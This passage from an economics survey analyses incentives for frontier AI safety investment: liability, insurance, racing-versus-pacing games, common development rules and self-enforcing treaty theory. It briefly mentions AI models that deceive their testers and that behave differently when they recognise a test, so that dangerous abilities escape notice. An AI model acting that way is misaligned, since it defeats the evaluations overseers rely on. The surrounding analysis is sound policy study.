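Tsoy's finding compares competing firms with coordinated ones, so it does not imply that more firms always bring more safety. As more agencies enter, each earns less and has less to gain from safety training, so its own target falls. The provider, however, has more customers and may train more. Total investment can therefore fall as the first few competitors enter and rise once there are many.

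The provider often invests too little in safety. Suppose extra training costs it 4 million dollars and saves its customers 10 million. If the provider can recover only 30 percent of that saving through higher fees, it would spend 4 million to gain 3 million, so it skips the training. The customers would gladly pay more as a group, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided whether to invest. Tsoy describes this as a collective action problem, and frontier developers are in the provider's position. A flat subscription fee gives the provider a stronger reason to invest than a charge for each use. In the model, fines for accidents and minimum safety standards also raise investment, though a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

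Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk. The cost formula assumes that accidents are frequent, increase in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with more data. A travel agency can count its chatbot's mistakes each month and see whether training has helped, but it has no such record for the risk that a model might help someone make a weapon. Training on more examples of refusals may also do nothing about a model that deceives its testers.

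### Liability, reputation and insurance

Competition rewards safety when a careless developer loses more than a careful one. Courts, customers and insurers can each make this happen, most effectively when harms are frequent, visible and small enough for the developer to pay for.

Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should be liable for *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm to society and *C* is the number of dollars consumers gain for every dollar of the firm's profit. For example, if consumers gain 3 dollars for each dollar of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay a quarter of the harm, or 2 billion dollars for a harm of 8 billion. Charging the firm the full 8 billion would make it hold back models that are worth releasing.

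A harm of 800 billion would call for damages of 200 billion, and a company that can pay only 50 billion has a quarter of the incentive it should have. Courts also have to connect the harm to a developer. If a model makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of criminals, most victims will never know the model was involved. When only one victim in 20 can prove a case, a developer that pays every successful claim in full still pays for only 5 percent of the harm. A court could compensate by multiplying the damages by 20, but the company would again have to be rich enough to pay them.

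Liability set at the right level makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also want smaller first-mover advantages and less similar technology, but accept that governments have few tools for either. Direct regulation of risky releases may then be necessary. Tan proposes combining liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, with sharing the prize, which makes being first less valuable. In the Oxford model, sharing the prize would have the same effect as lowering enmity.

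Reputation works faster than the courts because a customer can leave the day after a bad experience, which is why Tsoy's travel agencies invest so much. But when disasters are rare, customers have almost no record to judge by. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a developer that is ten times safer has a 99.9 percent chance, so their customers would see no difference.

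Tests could help buyers judge which models are safer, but testing has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may escape notice before release. It also counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, although most such efforts were still voluntary. These plans are some evidence that companies see an advantage in appearing careful, but weaker evidence of safety investment, because they do not show how much money and staff a company will commit, or how much delay it will accept, to follow them.

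Insurance can turn the risk of a future loss into an annual cost for a developer. If a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a $1 billion claim, an insurer needs to charge about $20 million a year to cover it, before its own costs. If outside inspections would halve the risk and the insurer can confirm this, the premium falls by $10 million, and the developer gains by paying for any inspections that cost less than that. If the insurer cannot check, insurance weakens the incentive to invest in safety, because the developer pays the same premium however careless it is.

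To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate the odds of a loss, but there is no claims history for catastrophes that have never happened. Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Choi and colleagues point out that banks, hospitals and other businesses increasingly depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could disrupt many of them at once. An insurer that covered them all would face their claims together. It would either limit its cover in advance or go bankrupt, and the public would bear the rest of the loss.

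## Models that compare racing with restraint and with a common rule

Most firms in these models make only one decision, choosing a level of safety or a release date. Two economics papers from the autumn of 2026 instead study the pace of development, so the safety investment they measure is mostly delay. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms will slow down without an agreement. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares a race with restraint by one developer and with a common rule for all developers.

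### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety research and public institutions also advance, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that is free of risk. Once the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the frontier is above the threshold, so a firm that falls behind faces the same risk as the leader.

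A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of racing adds 40 percent to a firm's profit growth, a year of racing by its rival takes away 25 percent, and the discount rate is 20 percent. Safety advances at half the racing speed, and the hazard anywhere above the threshold is 10 percent a year. Both firms start exactly at the threshold.

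If both developers race, their profits grow by 15 percent a year, but they discount later profits by 20 percent a year and face a 10 percent annual risk of losing them. When an income loses value faster than it grows, its worth in years of current profit is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.20 + 0.10 − 0.15), or 6.7 years of current profit. If both pace at half speed, profits grow by only 7.5 percent a year but the risk of loss is gone, so pacing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.075), or 8 years of current profit.

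In general, with a constant hazard *λ*, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) and joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)). Pacing is worth at least as much when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by advancing at *g* instead of 1. In the example it is 7.5 percent a year. At a hazard of 5 percent, racing would be worth 10 years of profit, and both firms would prefer to race.

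This calculation counts only the firms' lost profits and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

### What each firm does on its own

Both firms may prefer to pace together and still end up racing. If its rival will race regardless, a leader at the threshold that paces avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth, which is 20 percent a year in the example. It will pace alone only if the hazard is above 20 percent a year. When both firms pace, each also gains 12.5 percent a year from its rival's slower progress, so pacing together costs each firm only 7.5 percent a year.

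Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of hazard. They first consider strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, and test whether either firm could gain by changing its own strategy.

| Hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 7.5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 7.5% to 20% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% | Only pacing |

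The lower cut-off is the same as in the comparison of joint profits, but it follows from a separate argument. A firm that races from a level start never falls behind, so it can secure at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, neither firm will keep pacing. If pacing is worth more, each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race permanently. In the middle range this threat is credible, because the best reply to a rival that always races is to race too.

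In the low range, the game is a Deadlock. In the middle range, it is an assurance game, where talks could move the firms from racing to pacing. It is not a prisoner's dilemma in any range, because each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up and can respond before its rival builds a lead.

Some company heads describe their situation as an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if the others did. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum that January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

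Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of racing speed instead of 50 percent, the cut-offs in the example would drop to 3 and 8 percent. A hazard of 10 percent would then rule out the permanent race.

Pacing is harder to reach if capability is already above the threshold. A pause then leaves the firms exposed until safety catches up, because the models they have already built remain dangerous. In the example, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 13 months. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold.

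Firms that cooperate for profit may also choose something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is in the middle range and *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, the firms can sustain an arrangement in which they take turns developing beyond the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each accepts the other's turn because its own will follow. The example meets this condition, since 30 percent is less than 40 percent. A private understanding between developers could therefore slow the race but still leave the public with a risk that pacing would have removed.

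### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and risk only after deployment. A firm can then race in secret, and when its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. The rival cannot close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

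In the middle range, pacing now remains possible only if the delay is short enough. The limit is about 20 months with the example's hazard of 10 percent, and less than 4 months with a hazard of 8 percent, just above the lower cut-off. Beyond the limit, both firms would still be better off pacing together, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Above the upper cut-off, pacing remains possible however long the delay.

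Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This is a much smaller intervention than a common rule. It would not slow firms that prefer to race, but it could be enough to slow firms that would hold back if they could trust each other.

A little more transparency can also do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the risk ends once both have stopped. Each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster. If they learn somewhat faster, each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each may wait for the other to go first. At moderate levels of trust, this can eliminate an outcome in which both would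 have stopped at once, and only much faster detection restores it.

### The price of a month's delay

In Gan's model, three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for capability research. They choose once and do not respond to what the others do. Each puts another 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three developers put 50 percent into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, mainly through loss of control over AI.

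Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, defined as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. (If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39.) When all three developers put half of their computing power into research, another month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

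A developer that considers slowing down compares its part of this benefit with what it would lose. Suppose each developer has a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and one of the three also wins a prize worth 3. When they are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize and expects 2 in all. Finishing a month earlier brings two gains:

- The developer receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year.
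- Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent. That adds 0.05 to the expected 2, or 2.5 percent.

A month of delay by one developer therefore costs it 2.75 percent. One developer accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers that hazard by only a third of the value of a month. The lower hazard benefits its rivals as well, but it does not count their gain. It will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. Gan's general formula for this racing hurdle is

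*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent.

Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so each one's chance of winning the prize stays the same. A month's delay reduces the value of the payoffs by only 0.25 percent, because they come later, and the developers count the whole reduction in hazard. As a group, they should accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than in the race.

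### One restrained developer or a rule for all three

In the baseline, another month is worth less when development is already slower. Racing developers stop at 50 percent research, where another month is worth 8.3 percent. The common rule lowers research until another month is worth 0.25 percent.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
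| One keeps to 0.06% and two respond | 35% for the two rivals | 20 months for the two rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule does. Most of this reduction comes from removing one of three sources of danger. Risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the two rivals had not reacted, and their partial slowdown lowers it further to 57 percent. The result depends on Gan's assumption that each developer's research carries a third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's capability matters, one firm's restraint does not improve safety unless its rival also slows down.

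When one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals may not slow down. Gan finds that their response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline case is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small step by one developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, because rivals in their model slow down when one firm commits to caution.

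Gan's formulas also imply each developer's payoff in the cases that matter for an agreement, again measured relative to the value of its ordinary business.

| | The developer that acts alone | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 0.48 |
| One restrains itself and the others respond | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three follow the common rule | – | 1.59 |
| One breaks the rule and returns to 50% research | 2.24 | 0.54 |

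This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each would more than triple its payoff if all kept to the common rule, but a developer that breaks it gets 2.24 instead of 1.59. A developer that restrains itself alone loses about a fifth of its payoff, while its rivals double theirs. A voluntary pledge to slow down would therefore fail, as Gan also concludes.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sometimes keep such a pledge because each can punish the other by racing. Developers in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so they cannot keep it. Whether real developers could keep a pledge without an enforcer depends on whether they would notice a rival speeding up in time to react. Gan examines detection and response in a separate paper on restraint between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

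A common rule also achieves less if it cannot last long. If competition from abroad or political impatience limited the delay to one year, the best rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, about two-fifths of the full reduction. That would still be better than one developer holding back almost completely while the other two race.

In this model, developers race harder when there are more of them. With two, research drops to 11 percent and the risk to 53 percent. With four, research reaches 95 percent, the maximum possible after 5 percent goes to safety, and the risk is 81 percent. Each developer keeps its own computing power in this comparison, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool among more firms. In both models, having fewer competitors improves safety, but neither includes the higher prices and concentrated power that could result.

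### More safety spending without a speed limit

Suppose a rule makes every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but leaves capability research free. If research stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to about 46 percent. But better safety makes speed less dangerous, so the developers raise research to 75 percent, using all the computing power left after the safety minimum. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 53.6 percent, because the extra research cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

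Gan probably overstates this response. The developers' payoffs in the model include no revenue from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by ceasing to serve them. A real company needs that revenue to pay for computing power, and its investors would object long before it stopped serving customers entirely.

Safety spending has a larger effect when a rule also limits speed. With capability research held at 5 percent, Gan's formulas give a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if the safety share is 5 percent, and about 12 percent if it is 25 percent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a rule of this kind. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The project expects some of the safety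 work to advance capability too, by up to the equivalent of another 5 percent of computing power, so the risk would be higher than 12 percent.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Since each developer can still choose its research share, the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent and the race does not slow down. The audits could reduce risk by making developers do more or better safety work. In the model, developers would offset part of that benefit by racing faster, as they do under the 25 percent safety minimum. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so the result can't be used to estimate how many dangerous models they would catch.

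### Sharing the prize or the research

The race has two causes in Gan's model, and a government could act on either without setting a speed limit. If the prize no longer depended on who finished first, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 0.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. If developers still competed for the prize but each had to take into account the harm its research does to the others, the hurdle would be 2.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe 33 percent. The first change resembles Tan's proposal to share the prize, and the second resembles liability that a developer could afford to pay.

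Each change works well alone because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm to the industry needs three times as much added safety before it will give up any advantage, including a better chance of the prize. Gan therefore cannot give a single figure for how much of the race is due to the prize, since the figure depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize motive first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the other cause closes 39 percent. The average is 65 percent.

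Open source could deal with both causes at once. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier. No developer could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a developer win the prize. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so its effect on the hazard would grow in step with its effect on the arrival date. A developer deciding whether to do more research would then weigh the two effects exactly as the industry as a whole would. In this ideal case, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement.

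The ideal case is far from current practice. A developer that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best methods private can still race with them. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The hazard in Gan's model comes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so the model leaves out people who would use the findings to do harm. Publication on this scale would need its own agreement, because a developer that secretly withheld its findings could use everyone else's and get ahead.

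### The assumptions behind the numbers

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose writers say they are highly uncertain and give the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and chose the value of a head start, *κ*, so that racing developers would settle on that share. The racing figures are therefore inputs, and the 8.3 percent follows from them. The model's contribution is to calculate how far outcomes under a common rule or one developer's restraint would differ from that starting point.

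Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, which is about 7 times the reduction required under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, from 25 to about 4 percent, compared with 69 points in the baseline. The prize also explains less of the race, 44 percent on average instead of 65.

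Many experts would put the risk lower still. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher estimated it at 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were not asked to assume a rapid takeoff. The calibration doesn't work for risks below about 12 percent, because developers would then put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for finishing first.

The common rule is so slow partly because Gan assumes that delay costs the industry only 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. A fast-growing company might lose much more by waiting. If delay cost 9 percent a year, the developers' best common rule would give a takeoff of 55 months and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. At 33 percent a year, the takeoff would be about 37 months and the chance of catastrophe about 33 percent. Three developers would then race at 50 percent research even without a prize,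 because three times the monthly cost of 2.75 percent is already 8.25 percent. A common rule negotiated for the developers' own profit would still leave that 33 percent risk, though this is less than half the risk from racing.

Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, so a research share of 0.06 percent at the end would be more than all the computing power a developer had at the start. The direction of the results stays the same under many other changes to the assumptions. For example, if a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months, the common rule extends the takeoff to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. But if safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

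The weak point of Fudenberg and Koh's model as a guide to safety investment is that its safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Neither firm can raise it by hiring researchers or buying computing power, and neither can free-ride on the other's safety work. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. Developers who honestly disagreed about whether it was 5 or 15 percent a year could also disagree about whether there was anything to negotiate.

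*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that decides how much of one developer's computing power goes to safety and whether to take it from customers or from capability research. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and more of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. Early work helps more because it protects against all the danger still to come. The model replaces the developer's rivals with a fixed deadline, so it estimates how much safety work could reduce the risk, but not how much of that work competing developers would choose to do.

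## The theory of self-enforcing agreements

Gan's three developers would all gain from a common rule, but each would gain even more by breaking it while the others complied. Governments have the same problem with cross-border pollution, because no court or police force can make a country join a treaty or keep to it. Economists who study such treaties look for self-enforcing agreements, which are agreements that no party gains by leaving or breaking, even without a higher authority to enforce them.

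The economist Scott Barrett developed much of this theory. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) reached a similar result with a simpler model that needs only arithmetic.

### Ten parties, three members

Suppose ten parties can each make one contribution, such as a fixed amount of safety investment. A contribution costs its maker 2.5 and gives 1 to each of the ten, including the maker. Contributing therefore leaves a party 1.5 worse off, whatever the others do, so without an agreement nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. If all ten contributed, each would get 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

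In Barrett's model, each party first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose together whether to contribute, doing whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders decide separately. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because contributing would give them −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
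| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

Only an agreement with three members is stable. If one of the three left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 1.5 instead of 3, so it stays out. In a larger agreement, a member always gains by leaving, because the rest would carry on. For example, a member of a ten-party agreement would get 9 instead of 7.5 by leaving. The ten parties therefore end up with a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

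If *c* is the cost of a contribution and *d* is the benefit it gives each party, the number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. Everyone joins only if the number of parties is at most 1 + *c*/*d*, which is 3.5 in this example. A higher cost therefore brings in more members, as the example with the same ten parties shows.

| Cost of contributing | Members | Gain to each party if all contributed | Share of the possible gain achieved |
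|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

In Barrett's model, agreements achieve least when the potential gains from cooperation are largest. When contributing costs a lot, the remaining members would stop if one left, so none leaves. When it costs little, a few members would keep contributing on their own, so the others can free-ride. In one of his examples, 150 countries all cooperate because a contribution costs the contributor 149 and gives each country 1, but each country then gains only 1 from the whole agreement.

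### Four parties

With four parties and the original cost of 2.5, full cooperation would give each party 1.5. Again three join and get 0.5 each, while the fourth stays out and gets 3.

The agreement is more useful with four parties than with ten, because its three members are now most of the field. Together the four parties get 4.5 out of a possible 6, or 75 percent, compared with 30 percent when there were ten. But the agreement still has only three members, and staying out is just as tempting, since an outsider earns six times as much as a member. Barrett points out that joining is a game of chicken, in which each party would rather stay out but will join if too few others do. If the four decide one after another, the first refuses and the last three join. Four developers could spend a long time waiting for one another to commit.

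The 75 percent figure is also based on the assumption that the benefits of contributions add together. If the chance of a disaster depends mostly on the least careful developer, three careful developers achieve much less.

Barrett warns against applying the theory carelessly to companies, because courts can enforce a contract between firms where the law allows them to cooperate. Court enforcement is of limited help, because members in the model already keep all their promises and one party in four still stays out. A court cannot make a developer sign a contract, but a government can impose a common rule on all four.

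### Threats that members would carry out

The parties in this model decide only once, but real parties deal with each other for years and can punish a breach. Suppose all four parties contribute every year and threaten to stop forever if anyone cheats. A party that complies gets 1.5 a year, while one that cheats gets 3 a year until the others notice and 0 afterwards. If a party values a payoff a year from now at half as much as the same payoff today, cheating is worthwhile only if the others take more than a year to notice. With ten parties, the limit is about two and a half years, because each party would lose more if cooperation ended. In theory, patient parties that detect breaches quickly can sustain full cooperation in a group of any size.

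Barrett doubts that the loyal parties would carry out their threat to stop contributing after a breach, and a party that expects to be forgiven has no reason to comply. The three loyal parties get nothing if they stop, but 1.5 a year each if they forgive the cheat and start again. With ten parties, forgiving is worth 7.5 a year.

Barrett therefore considers only punishments that the others would still want to carry out after discussing it among themselves. Barrett proves that, in this model, none does better than a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheat has to contribute alone for as long as it cheated. During that time, each of the others gets 1 a year from the cheat's contribution and contributes nothing. With three parties, forgiving would give each of them only 0.5, so they punish, but with four it would give them 1.5, so they forgive. Repeated dealing can thus support full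 cooperation among three parties but not among four, the same limit as before.

Developers do lose less by punishing when there are few of them. Each would give up 0.5 a year by punishing instead of forgiving if there were four parties, and 6.5 if there were ten. Four developers might accept the smaller loss to show that they are serious.

Economists disagree about how much harder cheating makes the problem. Barrett argues that an agreement strong enough to stop parties from leaving will also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) points out that a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating, which makes compliance harder to secure than membership. Harstad's point seems stronger for AI developers, because much of their work is hidden from rivals. Fudenberg and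 Koh likewise found that hidden progress can make pacing impossible to sustain.

### Many members or deep commitments

The discussion so far has assumed that each party contributes fully or not at all. When parties can choose how much to contribute, negotiators can ask a lot of a few members or a little of many. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) contrasts "narrow but deep" treaties with "broad but shallow" ones.

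Suppose each unit that one of ten parties contributes gives all ten a benefit of 1, and the cost to the contributor is half the square of the number of units it contributes, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A party acting alone contributes 1 unit. If the members of a group want the best result for the group, each contributes as many units as the group has members. A more modest agreement might require only a quarter of that.

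| Agreement | Each member contributes | Total from all ten parties | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Three members, full ambition | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Ten members, a quarter of full ambition | 2.5 | 25 | 21.9 | – |
| Ten members, full ambition | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

The most ambitious agreement collapses because a party that left it would get 81.5 instead of 50. The modest agreement is self-enforcing because, although a party that left would save about 2.6 in costs, the other nine would lower their contributions to 2.25 each, and total contributions would drop by 3.75. It also produces more than the three-member agreement while requiring less of each member.

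Harstad's survey includes this result under the phrase "modesty may pay". Barrett, too, favors broad treaties for problems where contributing costs less when more parties take part. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that an agreement can be large and grow over time when its members cooperate only in part.

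Even so, the modest agreement delivers only a quarter of the contributions that would be best for everyone. Free-riding continues, but every member now does it by making a weak commitment instead of refusing to join.

This makes a good compliance record hard to interpret. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries keep their treaties mainly because of international norms, and that sanctions are seldom needed. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that countries comply because they avoid treaties that require much of them. Barrett's model supports neither side fully, since most countries stay out of an ambitious agreement even if all its members comply. A safety standard that every developer signs and keeps may require little more than they were already doing.

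*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behavior, and that progress on one of these usually weakens another. For example, if negotiators add penalties for missing a target, members may insist on an easier target to avoid the penalties.

### Penalties for staying out

A minimum-participation clause means that an agreement binds nobody until a certain number of parties have joined. If the clause in the first example required all ten, each party would get 7.5 if everyone joined and 0 if anyone refused. But if nine had signed, they could drop the clause, go ahead and get 6.5 each. The tenth knows this, so it stays out and gets 9. The clause is believable only if it requires three members, which is the number that would join anyway. With four parties, the three that had signed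 would gain only 0.5 each by going ahead without the fourth, so they could more easily stick to the clause.

Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum participation clauses require. He suggests that these clauses mainly help parties coordinate, since each can sign without the risk of acting alone.

The punishments so far consist of withholding contributions, which also hurts the members that do it. Members can avoid this by withholding something else from outsiders, such as trade. In the ten-party example, staying out saves a party 1.5. Suppose each member imposes a trade restriction that lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.3. Six members then lower it by 1.8, so the outsider would rather join, but four lower it by only 1.2, so it stays out. Joining is now an assurance game, and a clause that delays the agreement until six parties have signed can bring in all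 ten. With only four parties, each of the three members would have to lower the outsider's payoff by more than 0.5.

Outsiders will fear such a trade restriction only if members would impose it even though it may hurt members' own importers. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned trade with non-members in the chemicals it restricted. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because of leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to parties that an agreement does not bind. Members did not want production to move to non-member countries, and the ban would help prevent that. Leakage therefore makes free-riding more harmful, but it also gives members their own reason to punish it.

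A penalty is much weaker when the offender has to impose it on itself. Under the compliance rules of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett explains that the country could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one, or miss its target again.

### Nordhaus's climate club

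In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed enforcing climate policy with a tariff. Countries in the club would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide, for example $25 a ton, through taxes or tradable permits. They would also put the same tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

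Nordhaus first modeled the case without a tariff, in which ten equal countries acting separately would each set a carbon price at 10 percent of the efficient level. Stable agreements would have only two or three members. If the countries formed five pairs, the average price would rise to 20 percent of the efficient level.

Nordhaus then simulated the club with 15 countries and regions. If the United States alone stayed out, a 2 percent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, while its additional emissions would do $16 billion of damage to others. When he repeated this for each region, the penalties totaled $102 billion and the damage $124 billion. A small tariff would therefore charge outsiders roughly as much as the harm they do. He found that a fairly low tariff brings in most countries if the carbon price is at most about $50 a ton.

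Imposing the tariff is also profitable, so members have no reason to waive it for outsiders. In the simulation, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as the club's only member. But that gain depends on other countries not retaliating with their own tariffs. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and wants countries to amend the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Countries that expect to stay outside the club have a reason to oppose such an amendment. Barrett warns that broad trade penalties may seem illegitimate and start a trade war, and that more severe threats are usually less believable. Governments in the simulation also pursue only national economic welfare, so it leaves out those that would refuse to join on principle.

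Nordhaus prefers one carbon price for everyone to a separate emissions limit for each country, because separate limits can be renegotiated endlessly. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal. A single minimum for safety spending would be less open to such renegotiation than a separate quota for each developer.

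An outside penalty on AI developers would have to take away something they value, such as chips, cloud services or access to a large market. Developers control little of this themselves, so a club of them would probably need governments or suppliers to impose the penalty.

### Investing before the next round of talks

Climate agreements usually limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. Harstad shows that this can discourage investment by creating what economists call a hold-up problem. In his model, countries invest first and negotiate their emission limits afterwards. A country that already has plenty of wind power can meet a tight limit more easily, so the others demand that it accept one.

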